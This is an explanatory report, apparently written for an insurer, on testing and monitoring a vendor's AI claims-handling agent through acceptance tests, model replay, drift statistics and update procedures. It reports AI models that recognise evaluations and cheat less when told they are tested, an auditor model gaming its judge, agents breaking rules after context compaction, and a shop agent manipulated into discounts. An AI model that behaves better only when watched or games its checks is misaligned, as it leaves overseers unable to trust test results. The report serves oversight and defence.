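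Comparing two error rates takes more runs. Suppose the vendor's site has a rate of 2% and the insurer wants to notice if its own is 5%. It accepts a false-alarm rate of 5% and wants 80% power, which correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585.

The test needs about 585 claims on each side. With 100 on each side, its power falls to roughly 20%, so it would miss the rise about four times in five. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 claims on each side.

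Using the same claims at both sites makes a change in the agent easier to detect. Suppose the agent wrongly paid three of the 300 rerun claims in March and now wrongly pays nine, including the same three. If the insurer treats the results as two unrelated samples, the p-value is about 0.08. If it compares them claim by claim, six results have become worse and none has become better. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time. The insurer can make this comparison only if the vendor kept the outcome of every claim.

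### Showing that two results are close enough

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and looks for evidence against that assumption. With little data, it rarely finds such evidence, even when a difference exists. Suppose the agent wrongly pays one of 50 claims at each site. The observed error rates are identical, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends almost 9 percentage points in either direction. A vendor could therefore truthfully report "no significant difference" from a test that had little chance of detecting one.

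In equivalence testing, the insurer first chooses a margin, the largest difference in error rate it can accept. It then assumes that the true difference is at least that large until the data rule this out, which reverses the usual assumption of no difference. It calculates a confidence interval for the difference and accepts equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. If a lower error rate would be acceptable, the insurer can apply the margin only to increases. This is called a non-inferiority test.

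Nubank's live trial of a new model shows how much depends on the margin. The share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points. A satisfaction score fell by 1.21 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.97 to a rise of 1.55. Alcobaça and colleagues conclude that the new model matched the old one on satisfaction. That holds for a bank that would accept a fall of four points, but the data do not rule out a fall of more than three. (An equivalence test at the 5% level normally uses the slightly narrower 90% interval, which here still reaches a fall of about 3.5.)

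The required sample size depends heavily on the margin. These figures all assume 80% power. The last two rows also assume a true rate of 1% at both sites and a 5% chance of wrongly accepting an agent at the margin.

| What the insurer wants to establish | Claims needed |
|---|---|
| A rate below about 1%, if no violation occurs | 300 |
| A rise from 2% to 5% | About 585 on each side |
| A rise from 1% to 2% | About 2,300 on each side |
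| No more than 2 points worse | About 306 on each side |
| No more than 1 point worse | About 1,224 on each side |

The insurer should choose the margin from what errors cost. Here, each extra percentage point means about $9,000 a month in wrong payments.

### Replaying recorded requests

A checker can rerun selected past requests instead of setting new cases. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes this as a software substitute for hardware attestation. The checker runs the declared model with the recorded input and settings, then measures how closely the new answer matches the recorded one. If the match falls below a threshold, the check fails. The checker can choose the requests after the agent has answered them, so nobody can prepare special answers for the test.

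Zhou shows that if n replays all succeed, the share of requests on which the running model noticeably departs from the declared one is at most 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. With α = 0.05 and n = 300, this gives the same 1% limit as for the staged emails, because the calculation is the same except that it counts mismatches instead of disclosures. Zhou mostly uses the stricter α = 0.01, at which 300 replays give about 1.5%.

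The bound holds only under certain conditions:

- The replayed requests must be an independent sample of the agent's real work. If they are all simple windscreen claims, the bound says nothing about hail damage.
- The recorded inputs must be genuine. Zhou has the sender sign each input, so that a dishonest agent cannot invent one to suit its answer.
- The checker must have access to the same version of the model, which its maker may have withdrawn.
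- The model must give nearly the same answer each time. Zhou measured this for nine models with random variation turned off. Repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched in 98.7% of character positions on average, but those from Kimi K2.5 matched in only 16.9%. Answers from different models matched in 11.4%, so for a model like Kimi K2.5 this measure barely separates an honest answer from a substitute's.

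In another experiment, Zhou trained hidden faults into three small open models, and replay detected the altered models at least 90% of the time in every set-up. The training had changed the models' answers to ordinary requests, which a more careful attacker might avoid. A 1% bound would also not rule out a fault that appears in one request in 10,000. Replay tests only whether the declared model produced an answer, so if the March model misreads the insurer's policy wording, it will do so again in the replay and pass.

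### Looking for broken rules

A random sample of claims shows how often the agent goes wrong in ordinary work, but it may contain few requests near the limits of the agent's job. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, a program that writes test requests from the agent's own description of its job. It uses requests within the job (for the claims agent, perhaps a claim for a dented door), requests well outside it (a request to book a flight), and near misses that use similar vocabulary ("Will this claim raise my premium?").

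A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it keeps to the agent's description. AgentTrust then checks the trace and halves the score if the agent used a declared tool for a request outside its job. The score drops to zero if the agent answered a proper request from its model's general knowledge instead of using its normal tools, as a claims agent would if it quoted a repair price without opening the price list. If the agent uses an undeclared tool even once, its score for the whole test is zero. Without this rule, an agent that used an undeclared tool and then politely refused the request would get full marks for its reply.

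Red Hat reports that violations cluster around the near misses but publishes no rates, so AgentTrust is better treated as a test design than as evidence of how agents behave. AgentTrust tests only single exchanges. It also learns which tools are normal from the agent's behaviour on proper requests, which is easy with three tools but hard with dozens.

An agent may break some rules only after several messages. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, trained a small model, the auditor, to find such failures by acting as a customer. It talked to a flight-booking agent with eight tools and 20 rules, such as asking for confirmation before changing a booking. The auditor had 4 billion parameters, the agent's model had 30 billion, and the auditor saw only the conversation. Training rewarded the auditor for getting the agent to break different rules rather than the same one repeatedly,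 and for writing like a real customer.

In 50 new conversations, the best trained auditors exposed violations of 12 of the 20 rules. An untrained auditor with 30 billion parameters exposed violations of seven. Some of these scores came from a language model acting as judge, so two of the researchers labelled 208 of its decisions by hand. They agreed with each other almost perfectly, but the judge agreed with them only 39.6% of the time. One auditor had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When the researchers scored every rule with fixed program checks instead, the best trained auditors still exposed violations of 11 rules, while a fixed script of test conversations exposed violations of one. AgentTrust's text scores also come from a model, so the insurer should check a sample by hand.

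The fixed script did as well as the trained auditors once an expert had written down what would trigger each rule. An insurer that knows its own rules well can therefore do much of this testing by writing cases for each of them. The trained auditor is more useful for failures that nobody has thought of, but it rarely reached the rules that apply when the agent books or cancels, because more than 90% of the target's tool calls were searches. It exposed eight of the 20 rules on a target from a different model family. On another benchmark, which has ten rules, training raised the number exposed only from two to three.

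The insurer cannot use these results to estimate an error rate, because the auditor's conversations are not a random sample of real ones. An auditor that searches for failures finds far more than ordinary claimants would meet. If it finds none, the 1% bound still does not apply.

### When a model recognises the test

All these tests assume that the agent behaves in the test as it would in real use. Many models can tell the two apart, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 test and real transcripts and asked which were which. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each closed model family, the newest release did best. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*,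 reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to near the level of American ones within months.

A model does not necessarily behave differently when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues added or removed statements such as "this is a test" in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the answers. But a model may recognise a test without writing this in its reasoning, and would still recognise it if such statements were removed.

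The newest models give more cause for concern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compares how often two Anthropic models cheated on a task that tempts them to, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, although it had rarely cheated in tasks built to catch cheating. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating is large enough to take seriously.

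Anthropic's own audit of the related model Mythos 5.2 found similar evidence. In 43% of transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little indication of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. The direction matters to a relying party because a model might behave better when it recognises a test, or worse because it treats the consequences as unreal. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

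The insurer can measure part of this effect itself by running the same claims through the agent with and without a line that announces a test. If the error rate changes, the acceptance results probably overstate or understate the agent's accuracy. An unchanged rate is less informative, because the agent may have recognised the test both times.

### Realistic cases and a trial on real claims

Realistic cases make it much harder for an agent to recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The obvious clues in the conventional tests were exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". The researchers then took real conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had the model write the next reply. It labelled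 these as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

This method also gave better forecasts than a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For faults whose real frequency changed by at least half between releases, it correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts on the same kinds of fault. However, for GPT-5.4 it did not beat simply forecasting that every fault would stay as common as before. A million replayed conversations are also unlikely to contain a failure that occurs once in ten million.

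Tools are harder to make realistic than text. In a separate experiment with a programming agent, another model invented the tool results, and a third model had to tell the real record from a simulated one. It mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the level of guessing, when the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services. The insurer could similarly build its test system from a copy of its policy database from a known date. A database with only ten policies, or a claimant called "Test Customer", would show the agent that it was being tested.

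Real use can reveal failures that careful tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

The insurer can do the same on a small scale by giving the agent real claims while an assessor approves every payment. At 1,000 claims a month, it would have 585 results in under three weeks. The assessor should decide each claim before seeing the agent's answer, or the two will agree too often. The payment system should also send the agent its usual reply, because the agent would learn from a message such as "held for trial review" that it was being checked. The trial measures common errors well, but real claimants seldom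 hide instructions in their invoices. The insurer still depends on staged cases to test for such attacks, and the agent is more likely to recognise those as tests.

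## Watching for changes in behaviour during use

When the trial ends, the agent starts paying claims without an assessor's approval, and the evidence about it starts to go out of date. The insurer could repeat the acceptance test every few months, but an agent whose memory grows with every claim may change between tests. The insurer can also measure the agent's behaviour during use and use the results to adjust what the agent is allowed to do.

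### The case for behavioural attestation

The O'Reilly article argues that companies authorise agents as if they were ordinary software, which behaves the same way until the next release. An agent's credentials stay valid after its memory and context have changed how it behaves, because nothing in the credentials refers to behaviour. An occasional audit may find the agent acceptable on the day and still miss a gradual drift from what the reviewers approved.

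The article therefore proposes that an agent keep its access only while its behaviour resembles an approved baseline. A small shift might lead to closer monitoring or human review of risky actions. A larger one might end the agent's access to sensitive systems, and a severe one would lead to suspension. This is a form of behavioural attestation, meaning evidence from testing or monitoring an agent's behaviour that another party can check and use to decide on access.

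Watching for changes in behaviour suits the insurer because it doesn't depend on knowing the cause of a change. A substituted model, a shorter prompt or a memory full of bad examples could each change how the agent handles claims. The insurer can also observe many of the agent's actions because they pass through its own systems.

### What happened in Project Vend

The article's main real-world example is Project Vend, in which an AI agent ran a shop. The article describes a simulated retail environment where, over time, the agent gave more unauthorised discounts, believed increasingly implausible claims about authority, and followed rules less strictly.

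Anthropic's own account, *Project Vend*, instead describes a real shop, made up of a small fridge, some baskets and a payment tablet in the company's San Francisco office. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost real money. Only the supply side was partly staged, because the evaluation company Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler.

The report also describes an agent that was weak from the start. Employees tried to make it misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and persuaded it to give them discounts and free items. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the 25% employee discount, the agent announced that it would drop discount codes, then offered them again within days. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree, which would have been true on the first day. The report doesn't track discounts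 over time, so it doesn't support the claim that discounting increased. It does describe one temporary change, on 31 March and 1 April 2025, when the agent claimed to be a person who would deliver goods in a blue blazer. The agent then returned to normal, and Anthropic does not know exactly what caused the episode.

The behaviour changed later, mostly because people changed the agent. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the second phase, says that loss-making weeks largely disappeared after the agent got newer models, better tools and revised instructions. The agent was still too eager to please. Anthropic also added a second agent as its manager, and discounts fell by about 80%. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so a monitor that counted only discounts would have overstated the improvement. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for deals, which could have reduced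 discounts even if the agent was no harder to persuade.

Project Vend is therefore poor evidence of gradual drift. It also shows a weakness in letting an agent keep its access only while it behaves much as it did at baseline. The original shopkeeper could have kept its access if it kept losing money in the same way, while the improved one might have lost access for behaving differently. The insurer avoids part of this problem by testing the agent before admitting it, but it also needs to monitor whether the agent's decisions are right.

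### What to measure

For the claims agent, the insurer could track the following.

| Measure | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool choices | Share of calls that open photographs | The agent opens them but ignores them |
| Order of steps | Share of payments requested before the photographs were opened | Poor judgement after the right steps |
| Escalations and refusals | Share of claims sent to an assessor | The wrong claims go to the assessor, in the usual number |
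| Planted cases | Errors on old claims with known answers, mixed in with new ones | Failures on kinds of claim nobody planted |
| Confidence against accuracy | How often the agent is right when it says it is 95% sure | Errors on claims where it states no confidence |

Planted cases need particular care because an agent that recognises them as tests may handle them differently. The payment system must also intercept any payment on them.

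An agent's stated confidence can become misleading even if the agent expresses it in the same way. Suppose in March the agent said it was 95% sure of 400 claims and was right on 380. In September it says this of 600 claims and is right on 540. Its accuracy on these claims has fallen from 95% to 90%, and an assessor who doesn't check them would now miss 60 errors instead of 20.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 such measures, including the frequency and order of tool calls and the rate at which people have to intervene, into one index. The index signals drift if it falls below 0.75 in three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. The separate measures are useful, but the insurer should keep them apart because combining them can hide a serious change. Human intervention has a weight of about one-fifteenth, so if it went from its best value to its worst while every other measure stayed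 perfect, the index would still be above 0.9.

For fixed requests, *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, offers a simpler statistic:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)].

Here g is the type of outcome that a version of the system chooses for request x, such as answering, abstaining or escalating, and t and t+1 are consecutive versions. If 14 of 200 stored claims move between "refer" and "pay", in either direction, D is 7%. Some of the 14 changes may be improvements, so a change means only that somebody should inspect the claim. D also excludes a change from paying $600 to paying $1,450, because both outcomes count as "pay". *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting the effects of an agent's memory, looks more closely at the tool, the details sent to it and the order of steps. It measures the consequences separately, because a changed action may not be harmful.

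Every measure needs a baseline that includes ordinary variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports settings in which every repeated answer differed even though nobody had changed the model. If the insurer ran each stored claim only once in March, it couldn't tell whether D had risen above the level it would reach from repetition alone.

### Tool-use entropy before and after a shift

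The O'Reilly article lists rising tool-use entropy among its warning signs. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its calls over its tools:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool i. If the agent always used one tool, H would be 0 bits. With four tools used equally, it would be 2 bits. Suppose the insurer compares March with two possible Septembers.

| Calls | March | September: fewer photographs | September: fewer photographs, more emails |
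|---|---|---|---|
| Policy lookup | 400 (40%) | 400 (50%) | 400 (40%) |
| Open photographs | 300 (30%) | 100 (12.5%) | 100 (10%) |
| Email | 100 (10%) | 100 (12.5%) | 300 (30%) |
| Payment | 200 (20%) | 200 (25%) | 200 (20%) |
| Entropy | 1.85 bits | 1.75 bits | 1.85 bits |

In the middle column, the agent opens photographs a third as often as before, which could be expensive, but entropy falls by only 0.1 bits. An alarm set for rising entropy would not go off. In the last column, the shares for photographs and emails have swapped, and entropy is exactly the same because the formula does not depend on which tool has which share.

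Comparing the shares directly works better. A chi-squared test of March against the last column gives 200 with three degrees of freedom, far more than chance would normally produce. Calls within one claim are related, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests. Entropy is more useful for an agent like the article's market researcher, which began spreading its searches over more services.

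### Telling a changed agent from changed work

In September the insurer's manager noticed that payments had risen by a tenth after bad weather. Weather can also change other figures, such as the share of claims the agent refers to an assessor. Suppose the agent refers 2% of windscreen claims and 20% of hail claims. In March it handles 800 windscreen claims and 200 hail claims, and refers 56 of the 1,000. In September it handles 400 windscreen claims and 600 hail claims, and refers 128. The overall referral rate has more than doubled, but the agent treats each type of claim as it did before.

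The insurer should therefore compare hail claims with hail claims, which also helps it notice changes that affect only one type of claim. In an experiment in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), quality fell mildly for one group of tasks. A monitor that tracked each group separately detected the fall, but one that pooled all the tasks never did at any of three sampling rates. However, hail claims themselves can change, for example if a new kind of car is expensive to repair.

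Fixed probe tasks remove this uncertainty by giving the agent the same stored claims each time. *ProbeID* (2026) used this method on agents' tools, repeating fixed requests over 77 days. When reinstalled software changed a tool's behaviour, the behaviour changed once and then stayed the same, whereas outside services could stay constant, fluctuate or move steadily away from the reference. On day 69, the computer doing the measuring made one more tool appear to have changed. The insurer should rule out changes in its own test system before concluding that the agent has changed.

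Probes have to be run with the agent's current memory, or they will miss any drift that the memory causes. The vendor could run them on a temporary copy, so that the test claims don't enter the real memory, and then repeat them with the March memory. If the agent makes more errors only with the current memory, the memory is probably the cause.

In a parallel run, the vendor keeps a copy of the agent in its March configuration and gives it the same new claims as the current agent, but no power to pay or send emails. If hail claims have become harder, both agents should make more mistakes, but if only the current agent gets worse, harder claims are an unlikely explanation. The agents become difficult to compare once they act differently. If one asks the claimant for another photograph and the other doesn't, only one receives the reply, so the insurer should compare the first actions where they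 differ.

*LiveMACE* (2026) used a similar design, running each trading agent in live markets with and without memory. Memory lowered Gemini's return by 1.32 percentage points over the whole period but raised it by 0.53 points in the later phase. It lowered Qwen's return in both periods. A single comparison at the end would have hidden changes in the effect of memory.

If both agents call a model on another company's servers, an unannounced change to that model affects both, so running them in parallel won't reveal it. The insurer therefore also needs the fixed probes and their stored answers from March.

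### Checking every day without constant false alarms

Suppose the insurer tests the agent daily and raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 5%. If the agent never changes and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79, or 79%.

Li shows that this also happens with overlapping data. A test at the 5% level, rerun on a moving window after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing changed. In 60 separate runs that did contain a change, 16 alarms came before the change.

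The insurer could make each daily test stricter. If each test had a 0.17% chance of a false alarm (5% divided by 30), the chance of at least one false alarm over the month would be about 5%. But the insurer would have to fix the number of tests in advance, and the protection would last for only that month.

A sequential test lets the insurer look at the results as often as it likes and stop at any time. One kind works like a series of bets against the agent. Suppose an assessor checks ten randomly chosen payments a day, and the insurer tolerates an error rate of 2% but wants to notice a rise to 5%.

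1. The insurer starts with a score of 1.
2. For each wrong payment, it multiplies the score by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5.
3. For each correct payment, it multiplies the score by 0.95/0.98 ≈ 0.969.
4. It raises an alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

If the true error rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. At lower error rates, it tends to shrink. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the insurer continues. Statisticians call a score with this property an e-process.

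If the agent wrongly pays five of the first 100 checked claims, the score is about 5.1. If it wrongly pays ten of the first 200, the score is about 26, and the alarm has gone off by the 20th day of checking. If it wrongly pays two of the first 200, the score is about 0.013.

That low score would delay an alarm if the agent got worse later. After 1,000 checked claims at the March rate of 1%, the score would be so close to zero that it would take about 1,500 more claims at 5% to raise an alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) deals with late changes by using a weighted sum of scores that start at different times. The insurer could start a new score each month for a year, give each a weight of one-twelfth, and raise an alarm when the weighted total reaches 20. A score that started just as the agent got worse would need to reach 240 by itself, which would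 take about 350 checked claims. The overall chance of a false alarm would still be at most 5%.

Tracking five types of claim separately would also require raising the threshold for each type from 20 to 100, to keep the combined chance of a false alarm at 5%. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the usual trade-off in detecting changes, where fewer false alarms mean slower detection.

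The guarantee depends on where the comparison figure comes from. The insurer chose 2% as its tolerance, so that figure is exact. If it tested instead for any rise above the March rate, it would have to estimate that rate from 1,200 claims. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes, for a related test of agents' action sequences, that estimating the baseline from a sample weakens the exact guarantee. The false-alarm limit then holds only with high probability.

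The insurer may also use a language model to decide which payments are wrong, which saves assessors' time. That model can change too, so the score may fall even if the agent hasn't changed. Li proposes having the judging model regularly re-mark a fixed set of cases that people have already marked. Since the cases and the human marks never change, any real shift in the results must come from the judge. The method detected an unannounced change of judging model in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, the method identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs.

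### Evidence from long-running agents

Much of the available evidence for drift comes from experiments lasting minutes or hours. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a fictional investment fund for 30 steps. The agents' instructions were to maximise profit, but messages during the task urged them to reduce emissions. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its instructions, while the seven newer models showed almost no drift.

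The newer models were less reliable when they continued work in which GPT-4o-mini had already strayed from the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually kept straying. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal, and in a harder variant only GPT-5.1 did. A model that resists pressure in a fresh test can therefore still follow bad examples in its history.

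Agents can also lose their instructions. When an agent's history becomes too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, followed by routine work and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule with the full history available, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of cases. The rate was 38% when the summary dropped the rule and zero when the summary kept it.

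The violation rate depended on both the method of compaction and where the rule was placed. As Chen tightened the limit on the summary from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%. Rules in the system prompt were unaffected because the harness preserved it, but compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules in a user's message and 45 for rules in memory. The claims agent's instruction to refer claims above $2,000 is in its system prompt and should survive. An assessor's message in July asking it to double-check a certain garage might be lost, even if no file or prompt template had changed. Chen found that adding the rule back after every compaction prevented the violations in the main experiment.

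Longer experiments are less controlled. In Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026), four models each ran a station. Android Authority's *Gemini, Claude, and ChatGPT were asked to run a radio station* (2026) reports that the models began with identical instructions but developed very different habits, with Gemini fixated on pairing tragedies with pop songs and Claude trying to quit. With one station per model, it is hard to separate the effect of accumulated history from the model's own tendencies and chance. Rath reports success rates of 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones, but these figures come from a simulation with artificial labels and do not show how often real agents drift.

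### When the model changes partway through

A host or harness may switch models during a task, for example to save money. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 58,000 runs of programming agents. When a cheaper model started the task and a stronger one took over with the full history, the result was much closer to the cheaper model's than one might expect.

| Share of tasks solved | Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol |
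|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% |
| Switch to the stronger model, with full history | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Same switch, with edited files but no history | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% |

Switching from the weaker model to the stronger one recovered 47% of the difference between the two Claude models and 36% of the difference between the two GPT models. Removing the weaker model's history helped in both cases. When the switch went the other way, removing the stronger model's history made the weaker model do worse.

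Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, found that models also copy their predecessor's way of working across separate sessions. In a shopping task, the larger Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned budgets and checked its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. It did so almost as rarely as the smaller model after inheriting that model's history, and the smaller model did so more often after inheriting the larger one's. The changes in performance remained when the researchers compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures, so inherited mistakes do not fully explain them.

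Replacing the history with a summary reduced the copying but did not always improve scores. Across three kinds of task, the larger model's average score after a switch rose from 23.7 to 29.9, while the smaller model's fell from 28.6 to 14.7.

These results mean that the insurer cannot use separate tests of two models to predict how an agent that switches between them will behave. They also suggest that a substitution can affect the agent after it ends. If a reseller serves a cheap model for a month and then restores the right one, the agent will pass an identity test, but its memory may still contain the substitute's notes and habits. The insurer should run its probes again with that memory before relying on the March figures.

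### Objections to monitoring behaviour

An agent that adapts well also moves away from its baseline. If garages start sending repair videos, a good claims agent will use its tools differently, and a strict monitor would penalise it. The O'Reilly article accepts that some drift is legitimate and relies on graduated responses. This helps, but somebody still has to judge whether the change is an improvement. The insurer can investigate when tool use changes, and restrict the agent only if it makes more errors or skips compulsory steps. If the insurer approves the new behaviour, it can add a new baseline. It should also keep the March one, because a series of small approvals could otherwise add up to a large change that nobody would have accepted at once.

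Rare but serious failures are harder to detect by monitoring averages. Suppose the agent starts sending one claimant's medical details to another in one of every 10,000 claims. At 1,000 claims a month, this would happen about once every ten months, and none of the averages would visibly change. To catch such failures, the insurer needs rules that check each action, such as one that blocks an email whose recipient doesn't match the claim. It should also investigate a single serious violation without waiting for a statistical test.

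In *Identity is not enough*, a presentation at an International Telecommunication Union workshop, Gorlla (2026) argues for checking every output in this way. He says such a check at a Lloyd's of London insurer caught an AI-generated false positive with more than $1 million at stake, even though the agent's identity and authorisation were valid. The presentation gives too little detail to assess the case, and Gorlla's company, CTGT, has an interest in the idea. Checking each output also finds only what the check's rules describe.

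The most practical objection is that the vendor may refuse to share the agent's logs because they reveal the agent's prompt or other customers' data, or may share only the logs it chooses. Gorlla proposes a common format for signed records that state which policy a system checked an output against and the result, and a standard way for a relying party to request them. The vendor could then share results without handing over whole conversations. But no shared standard exists yet, and the vendor's signed records could still be false or leave out the worst cases.

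The insurer can avoid some of this dependence by using its own logs of what the agent looks up, pays and refers. It can also plant old claims without telling the vendor which ones, and have its own assessors check a random sample of payments. It cannot see the agent's reasoning or stated confidence unless the vendor passes them on, and it cannot see emails the agent sends from the vendor's servers. The contract could require those emails to go through the insurer's mail system so that the insurer has its own copy.

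## Handling updates and withdrawing permission

Even if monitoring finds nothing wrong, the vendor will sometimes have to change the agent because the model's maker retires the model or somebody finds a security flaw in a tool. The insurer can't refuse every change, because the agent would become less secure and eventually stop working. But accepting them all would soon leave it with a different agent from the one tested in March. The insurer therefore needs a way to decide which changes require new tests, and a way to withdraw the agent's permission when a change goes wrong.

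### From notice to renewed permission

The two companies could handle a planned change as follows.

1. The vendor gives notice, listing the fields of the baseline record that will change, the reason, the date and its own test results.
2. The insurer classes the change as routine, material or urgent. A routine change stays within limits that the companies agreed earlier, such as a monthly price list in which no price moves by more than 10%. A material change could affect how the agent handles claims. An urgent change fixes a fault that is more dangerous than an untested fix.
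3. The vendor installs the new version in the copy of the insurer's systems, and the insurer reruns the tests for that kind of change.
4. If the agent passes, the vendor signs a new baseline record with the new results and a new expiry date. Both companies keep the old record.
5. The insurer adds the new configuration hash to those that its payment system accepts, and sets a date for removing the old one. If the agent fails, only the old configuration keeps its permission.

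A routine change skips the tests but still gets a new record. For an urgent change, the vendor installs the fix first, and an assessor approves every payment until the tests finish. At 1,000 claims a month, that is about 33 claims a day.

The size of an edit doesn't reliably show its class, since the vendor could remove the instruction to compare invoices with photographs by deleting one line. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a better test from draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The test is whether an update opens new routes of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The insurer could apply the same test to the risk of wrong payments.

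Schnurr also notes that changes to human oversight can alter a system's risks. If the insurer halved its team of assessors, they would miss more of the agent's mistakes even though the agent was the same. The insurer should therefore put its own changes through this procedure too.

### Which tests to repeat

Schnurr explains that, under the European Commission's *Blue Guide* to product rules, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. Those aspects are harder to identify in an agent. For example, Anthropic's limit on the length of Claude Code's replies also lowered the agent's score on an evaluation. Every row of this table therefore includes some ordinary claims. "Paired claims" are stored claims that both the old and the new version handle.

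| Change | Tests | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The whole acceptance test, 200 invoices with hidden instructions, and a new sample of the model's answers for later identity tests. Repeat 300 claims with the agent's existing memory | New weights can change any behaviour, and the new model may copy habits from the old one's notes |
| System prompt | 300 paired claims, the 300 staged emails, and cases written for each rule that the edit touches | A short edit can remove a whole step |
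| Tool | 300 paired claims that use the tool, including some in which it refuses a request or times out | The model relies on the tool's definition, and many faults appear only when a call fails |
| Memory (a bulk import, a deletion or a new rule about what may enter) | 300 claims with the old memory and again with the new one | Everything else stays the same, so a difference probably comes from the memory |
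| Filter | 200 invoices with hidden instructions and 300 honest claims | A looser filter admits attacks, and a stricter one blocks honest claimants |
| Serving software | An identity test against the model's stored answers, and 300 paired claims | Such a change should not affect the answers, but faults in serving software have done so |

A change that introduces errors in 3% of claims would cause at least six new errors in the 300 paired claims about 88% of the time. A change that introduces errors in 1% would do so only about 8% of the time, so the insurer still needs its daily checks after a pass.

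When several parts change together, the insurer should test them together. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o combined changes that had each looked beneficial.

### Keeping an old version

The vendor can reduce changes by pinning, which means requesting a dated version of the model instead of a name that always points to the newest release. Pinning gives the insurer time to test a replacement while the old version still works. But it also keeps the old version's weaknesses. For example, if a newer model resists hidden instructions better, an insurer that stays with the March model remains easier to attack.

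Pinning also lasts only as long as the model's maker allows. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires earlier retirement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and warns that requests to a model fail after its retirement date.

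Sixty days' notice is tight for the claims agent. The vendor might take three weeks to adapt the agent to a new model. The insurer would then need about a week for the acceptance test and 18 days for a trial on 585 real claims. That leaves two weeks for anything that goes wrong, and less if the vendor is slow to pass on the notice.

The deadline also depends on where the vendor buys the model. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* gave 1 May as the last date for Claude Opus 4 on the company's data platform. The model lasted until 15 June on Anthropic's own service, according to Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*.

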